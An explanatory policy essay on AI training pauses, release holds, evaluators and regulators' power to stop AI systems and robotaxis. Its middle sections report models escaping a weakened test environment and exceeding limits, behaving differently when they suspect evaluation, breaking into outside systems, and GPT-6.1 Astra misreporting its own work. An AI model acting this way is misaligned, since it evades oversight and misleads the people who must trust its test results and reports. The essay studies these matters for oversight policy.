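OpenAI ended the September pause on 1 October. The Tribune quotes a company statement that this was 11 days after the pause began, which would put the start on 20 September. Reports disagree about when the incident behind the pause happened. Some also date it to 20 September, while the Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says only that the incident happened in September.

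OpenAI used those 11 days to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found flaws the company hadn't known about, which it repaired before restarting. A pause that leads to repairs is more likely to have reduced the risk than one in which people simply wait. But if the agents found most of the easy flaws and few of the hard ones, a more capable model could still find the rest.

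No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company acted proactively, to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, while smaller experiments continue.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the big run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers keep improving their methods while the run waits. By the same model, the 14-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI was speeding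 up its own development. These forecasts rest on many assumptions, and Lifland wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, but they suggest that a short wait applied to every new model can have more effect than a longer delay applied once.

Anthropic, however, said it wanted the delay for a different reason, to have time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve alignment. If the company had trained the model before securing it, someone could have stolen the weights in the meantime, and later security work could not have undone the theft. So the delay could be worthwhile even if it slows progress by only two days, provided that the security work gets done.

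METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If security staff worked no faster than last year, they would need longer pauses or more colleagues to keep up. Anthropic is adding security staff.

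### Models that suspect a test

All of these gates depend on how a model behaves during testing. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios, using a deliberately weakened test environment. The model could solve most of the scenarios only by breaking out of that environment. Help Net Security reports the share of scenarios in which each model went beyond its limits.

| Model | Share of scenarios |
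|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in about five months is large. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results may reveal little about how it usually behaves.

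Anthropic could compare scenarios in which the model said it suspected a test with those in which it didn't. If it broke the limits in 1% of the first group and 10% of the second, the overall figure would understate the risk. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Anthropic also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of the model's work inside the company, outside testing and studies of what happens inside the model. The transcripts may be the most useful of these because they come from real work, but the company is already using the model by the time it has them.

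The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before its release. Outside testers have less reason than the laboratory to want a good result, but they can still miss a fault if the model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested.

### Written thresholds, incidents and judgment

Of the nine decisions in the two tables, only the limits on GPT-6 Astra's cyber features clearly followed a threshold that the company had written down beforehand. The August training pause partly did, because OpenAI acted on both early evidence about the same threshold and the July incident. The September pause followed an incident. Government directives led to the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The companies seem to have made the other decisions on their own judgment.

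Relying on judgment isn't necessarily worse than relying on written thresholds. It would have been foolish to release GPT-6.1 Astra just because nobody had set a threshold for a model that reports inaccurately on its own work. A company that acts only on written thresholds will miss dangers that nobody had thought of when it wrote them, just as AECL's safety analysis missed software errors. But a company that relies on judgment could release a similar model next time, perhaps in a quarter when sales are poor, without breaking any rule. After a hold like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI could use what it had learned to set a written threshold, for example by publishing the largest share of tasks in which a model may exceed its authority and still pass.

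The record also does not show how much harm the gates prevented. If nobody used Mythos Preview for a serious attack between February and June, that could be because Anthropic held it back or because nobody would have tried. The strongest evidence that a gate was useful is a fault that staff found and repaired during the delay. There is good evidence of this kind for OpenAI's September pause, which led to specific repairs. There will be good evidence for Anthropic's November hold if the company shows that its new classifiers stop dangerous requests that the old ones let through.

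### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can fairly easily verify that a company has restricted a release. Anyone can see whether a model is on sale, and outside testers can check whether it refuses the requests it should. But outsiders can't see the internal tests behind the decision, or whether a model the company says it held back was ready for release anyway.

A delay in training is much harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had just finished another round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Both are guesses, but outsiders can do little better.

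Anthropic's claim has some further support. On 26 October, before its shares went on sale, the company told investors in a formal filing that it had chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the weights. Even Tech Trenches, which thinks the publicity is self-serving, believes something was moved, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. The filing also shows that the delay wasn't a new decision when Amodei announced it.

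Laboratories often disclose these decisions late. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but announced it on 23 October, so for three weeks anyone outside the company who had found a flaw in the repairs could not have objected to the restart. According to KTVU, Google disclosed incidents from May only in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Independent evaluators working inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept many of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The review is useful evidence that outsiders can find what a company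 has missed, but they should also return to check the fixes, as a hospital inspector normally would.

Anthropic has brought in METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, with what it calls "employee-like access". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, another commentary on the company, says that laboratories haven't given evaluators the full access this promises, partly to protect trade secrets. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and then published their findings, but according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers know that METR saw the evidence and what it concluded, but they can't check its reasoning.

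Evaluators could confirm a training delay without revealing any secrets. A company would tell them the planned start date in advance and let them see its computer records. They would then publish when the run was due to start, when it started, and whether the security work was finished. The 14-day waiting period needs a similar check, because Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. An evaluator could randomly sample 100 jobs that used the new model during those two weeks and report how many looked like ordinary work on making models more capable.

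## Who can order a stop, and do voluntary pauses survive competition?

An evaluator who finds that an AI laboratory has violated its own waiting period can tell the public but can't make the laboratory stop. Only the developer, the deployer or a government can order a stop, and the party that knows most about a danger often has the most to lose by acting on it.

| Party | What it knows | Its incentives | How quickly it can stop a system |
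|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Internal tests, logs and unreleased models | Stopping costs it revenue and its lead, but an accident could cost more | Within hours, for everyone who uses its servers |
| Deployer | What happens to its own patients or passengers | It has paid for the system and may depend on it | Within minutes, but only on its own premises |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer lets it see | It earns nothing from a release but needs the developer's goodwill | It can't; it can only report |
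| Government | What companies disclose, plus complaints and its own tests | Officials want to prevent disasters, but may also favour an industry or a company | From hours to years, depending on the law |

Robotaxis are a good test of these differences because the same company usually develops and deploys them, so a conflict over stopping is between the company and the government.

### How California stopped Cruise

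On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. The DMV said the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate later found that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. The firm also found that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging, although many people at the company already knew about it.

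The DMV received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. Cruise could have stopped its cars on the first morning after the crash, whereas the DMV acted 22 days after the crash, though only 11 days after receiving the video.

The DMV could act this quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. It also didn't have to prove that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, which would have taken many more miles of data. One of its grounds was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A rule like this gives a company a reason to be candid about embarrassing facts, because hiding a crash can harm the company more than the crash itself would.

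### Waymo and the school buses

Two years later, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases by late November 2025 and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were catching buses. Waymo declined. It had already changed its software, and in December it filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. The recall consisted of that software change, so Waymo didn't take the fleet off the road.

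Nobody had reported an injury, and Waymo's overall record gave it a reason to keep operating. But the school district reported more violations after the update, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. A company that claims to have fixed a fault should have to show that the fix works, ideally before its cars drive near school buses again.

The district had asked for much less than a shutdown. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days, so parking all of them for a month might lead to nearly four more such crashes. If Austin has a tenth of the fleet, the cars drive evenly through the day, and the request covers three hours a day, granting it for a month would lead to about 0.05 more. The safety benefit of an average robotaxi mile is therefore a poor argument against keeping the cars away from school buses until the software works,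 even though it is a good argument against parking the whole fleet.

The federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had begun investigating in October. It can order a recall if a company refuses to start one, but that power is of little use if its staff don't have time to read the crash reports. Stanford CIS (2026), a law school centre's commentary on automated vehicles, calls NHTSA and the federal truck regulator "tiny, underresourced agencies with huge mandates", and points out that cars need oversight for the decades they stay on the road.

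### What European regulators can withdraw

The EU's AI Act gives authorities the power to stop AI systems. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system is dangerous and breaks the Act, it can order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, normally within 15 working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority can ban or restrict the system. It can also demand action against a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's health or safety, which matters because nobody can foresee every fault when writing the rules.

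The Act also requires companies to stop some systems themselves. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A deployer that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital with reason to think its triage tool is dangerous therefore can't keep using it while it waits for the vendor to reply.

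The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can ask a provider to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU has little experience with stopping AI systems under these rules. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so no authority can yet have withdrawn a system for breaching them. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only in August 2026, and the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that year came from the companies themselves or from the US government.

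### American promises and state laws

The United States has relied more on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company promised four layers of protection, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Staff monitor the models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

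The accord doesn't create a government auditor or a common way of testing, and it sets no conditions that would require a pause. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its models' dangerous actions, the company would be committed to fixing the monitoring, but not to switching off the model in the meantime. The board committee could insist on a shutdown, and a good one might, but that would mean stopping the company's main source of income.

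California, New York and Illinois have binding frontier AI safety laws, but these deal mainly with disclosure, and none expressly lets officials order a model off the market. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

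These laws can make a voluntary pause enforceable, because California can fine a company that releases a dangerous model its own framework said it would hold. But that also gives companies a reason to promise less. The commentator thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and sees this as a sign that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

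### The stop that Washington ordered anyway

In June 2026, the US government stopped two frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

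The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It examined a demonstration and found that the method had revealed a few minor, already known security flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right because the government didn't publish its evidence.

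NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon. After about two weeks, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Neither side explained what had changed technically. OpenAI complied with a similar request to release its upcoming models first to a small group of trusted partners, but warned that such oversight shouldn't become the long-term default.

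According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the order most likely rested on a 2018 export control law, under which the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence. Officials have mostly used such letters for computer chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog gives reasons to doubt that the law reaches this far. Each answer a model gives may count as an export to the person who reads it, but the order covered the models themselves, and the department has said that merely potential access to controlled information isn't an export.

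The order was much faster than California's action against Cruise, but it was badly matched to the danger. If Fable's safeguards had a flaw, an American criminal could exploit it as easily as a foreign one, and a foreign doctor asking about drug interactions posed no threat. The government set no public condition for lifting the order, so Anthropic's customers couldn't tell whether they would get the model back in a day or a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three largest developers, had been friendlier to federal involvement earlier that month, when they all welcomed a presidential order on reviewing frontier models (Fortune, 2026).

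### Why a company might not pause alone

If governments can't order a stop, or don't, safety depends on companies choosing to pause. The usual objection is that a company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that don't.

In this example with invented figures, two companies each earn 100 if they keep pace with each other. Pausing costs a company 10, and if it pauses alone, it also loses 30 to its rival. Each company would lose 200 in a catastrophe, which has a 30% chance if both continue, 20% if one pauses and 10% if both pause. The table shows each company's expected payoff.

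| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A 70, B 70 | A 20, B 90 |
| **A continues** | A 90, B 20 | A 40, B 40 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause, which leaves each with 70, to a race, which leaves each with 40. But whatever B does, A gets 20 more by continuing, and the same is true for B. So both continue, even though both understand the danger.

Unlike a promise to pause, a penalty changes these figures. Each company would do better to pause if continuing brought a fine of more than 20. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 40, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can check a pause.

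A company might also pause alone if it would lose little by doing so. If it would lose less than 10 to its rival, rather than 30, it would do better to pause regardless of what the rival did. The loss could be that small if the pause were short, or if the company were so far ahead that customers had no better product to switch to.

The example includes only the companies' losses. In a real catastrophe, most of the victims would have no financial stake in either company, so a government could have good reason to order a pause that neither company wanted.

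### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's rules once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to what one would expect from the example. An unconditional pledge is easy to maintain while the danger is years away, but becomes hard to maintain once a rival is close behind. The new condition limits pauses to cases where Anthropic could stop without falling seriously behind.

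Anthropic had revised an inconvenient promise before. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released its first model to need third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's policy then contained broad capability thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning signs it had also promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy. A company may have good reasons to revise old rules, but a competitor deciding whether to pause as well can't rely on a rule that the company can revise whenever it likes.

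### The pauses that happened anyway

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from February to June 2026 and delayed its next training run that November, while its competitors carried on. Both decisions also contradict the competition argument in its simplest form. The Mythos hold is the better evidence because it kept a finished product off the general market and, by Dario Amodei's account, probably used up much of Anthropic's lead. It also began in the same month that the company dropped its pledge, so a company may pause even if it hasn't promised to.

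The training delay is weaker evidence. Protecting a model's weights from theft is in Anthropic's own interest, since a thief could hand them to a competitor. Smaller experiments continued and new products went on sale. Tech Trenches reports that before its shares were listed, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. Still, there was no sign that they thought it would be ruinous.

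Pauses may set companies back further as AI speeds up its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace by October, with a central estimate of about 2. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that figure. If a six-week pause stopped all progress, Anthropic would therefore lose as much progress as it would have made in eight to 18 weeks at the earlier pace. A company with a three-month lead might have accepted a six-week pause at the earlier pace but not at the faster one.

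Amodei thinks competition can also favour safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's decision to match Anthropic's promise to let evaluators work inside the company gives this some support. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so it doesn't show that rivals would copy a long pause. thezvi also objects that Anthropic is racing to build more powerful AI at the same time, which encourages others to race too, although a company can set a good example without being in the lead.

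Support for a slowdown outside Anthropic has been broad but not universal. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call in September, while Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed it. On the day Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI called on every frontier laboratory to commit to never building superintelligence if that meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI gave no numerical threshold, no timetable and no body to enforce the commitment. In the two-company example, a joint statement like this would not change any of the figures.

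### How much the embedded evaluators can see

An evaluator inside a company could make a voluntary pause easier to trust. Anthropic has partly provided the "employee-like access" it promised in September, but only to one organisation. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees couldn't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

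Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove certain information. METR has the highest level, with similar rights to publish, and can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest level, so it needs permission to publish on the subject that matters most to public health. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after this review.

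METR's November findings on the pace of Anthropic's research give an idea of how redactions work in practice, although they came from an earlier project. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, said that project was separate from the embedded evaluators and conceded, "We redacted a lot". In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explains that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have helped other companies speed up too. That is a real danger, but it also means the public can't see the facts most relevant to whether Anthropic should slow down. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redacted parts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how long the acceleration might last.

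METR has shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the company's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. According to Scripps News, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to and free use of their models. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and an organisation that needs to be invited back may be tempted to soften its criticism.

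Six people also can't read every record. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs compares them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners at large banks. KTVU mentions that Anthropic's staff went through 141,000 test runs to check whether its models had broken into outside systems. At five minutes each, six people would need about a year to read them all. If only three runs contained a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 2% chance of including one. Evaluators therefore need software to search the records, and they have to test that it finds break-ins they already know about.

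None of this gives an evaluator the power to stop a deployment. If METR discovered that a safeguard had failed, it could tell Anthropic and eventually the public, but it would then have to wait for Anthropic to act. Anthropic could change that by promising to suspend a model whenever an evaluator reports a specified kind of failure, until both agree that the failure is fixed.

### Amodei's proposals for binding rules

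Amodei himself says that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. In November 2026 he outlined a law for developers at or near the frontier. It would require them to:

- assess a model's risks, including before they train it or use it internally;
- have government agencies, or outside organisations that the government licenses, test their models;
- admit evaluators with employee-like access;
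- wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones;
- meet safety standards before pushing capabilities further.

According to KTVU, he also wants to bar companies from training or releasing a model that crosses a set level of ability unless its safeguards have improved to match. That would create a legal trigger for a pause, which the United States lacks. A hospital or school could also complain about a model to someone other than the company selling it.

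The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, according to Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model*, while Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. With a 14-day wait, the July model could have been helping to improve its successors by mid-August at the latest. With a 90-day wait, it couldn't have started until October, when the third model was finished or nearly so. But the rule would apply only to a "much more capable" model, so a company could try to avoid it by releasing many small improvements.

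Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with it. But he opposes a complete stop to AI development. He argues that authoritarian states might then get ahead, that people would lose great benefits, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

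Anthropic had been lobbying for something weaker a few weeks earlier. According to Tech Trenches, a draft bill that leaked in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge for a halt, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A medical chatbot that wrongly reassured ten people a day might never meet that threshold, because no single day's harm would be large enough. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, a provision Anthropic later said it would change.

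### Objections that the rules are too weak

Critics who think the danger is much greater see a waiting period as a distraction. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would keep one company from having to pause alone, at least within the United States, but regulators would need a way to tell that a system is too powerful before anyone builds it.

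thezvi supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that it would force anyone to do much. A company that wants to evade the rules could write a long risk report that reveals nothing, and the major laboratories already test their models before release. What matters is who decides that a report or a test result is bad enough to stop a release. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every country and company joined it. The answer would separate the competition argument from the others. If Amodei would welcome a universal pause, his main objection is that rivals wouldn't join, and treaties and inspections could help with that. If he wouldn't, no amount of verification would change his mind.

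Congress is considering a more detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It would have the Commerce Department license private organisations to assess the largest developers, and would allow emergency restrictions when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act earlier, when an assessor finds a gap in a company's protections. This is a good objection for dangers like an epidemic, because somebody may already have what they need from the model by the time the risk is plainly imminent.

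Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that one of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House might be able to vote on a combined AI bill in December. The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, so a weak final version could leave the country with less protection than it has now. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Democrats take control of both houses in January, so whatever doesn't pass this year will face a different Congress.

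### Objections to giving a regulator this power

Other critics worry more about the regulator than about the companies. In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, amuseonx imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, every appointment takes nine months, and an engineer whose design fails never learns why. The shortage of inspectors would work like a ban. If 30 new AI models a year needed approval and the licensed assessors could handle 24, six would still be waiting at the end of the first year and 12 at the end of the second, however safe they were.

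The bill addresses some of this. It would require continuous outside assessment only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and a government watchdog would examine the market for assessors every year. Amodei's outline doesn't yet have such details. A company that has just raised $81 billion can easily afford a 90-day wait and a team of evaluators, as Tech Trenches notes, while a smaller one trying to catch up may run out of money. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, called Amodei's September proposal unrealistic and mostly aimed at political control of AI.

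R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* uses the example of automated vehicles to argue that policy should be based on real-world results, not "speculative fears". Relying on such results works for ordinary crashes, but not for a model whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

The export order against Anthropic is a stronger reason to distrust a regulator, because officials shut down two products overnight without telling the public what their evidence was or what would allow a restart. By contrast, when California's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, it published its grounds and told the company what steps it had to take to get them back. It also let Cruise keep testing with a safety driver, so the company could work on the fault without putting an unsupervised car on the street.
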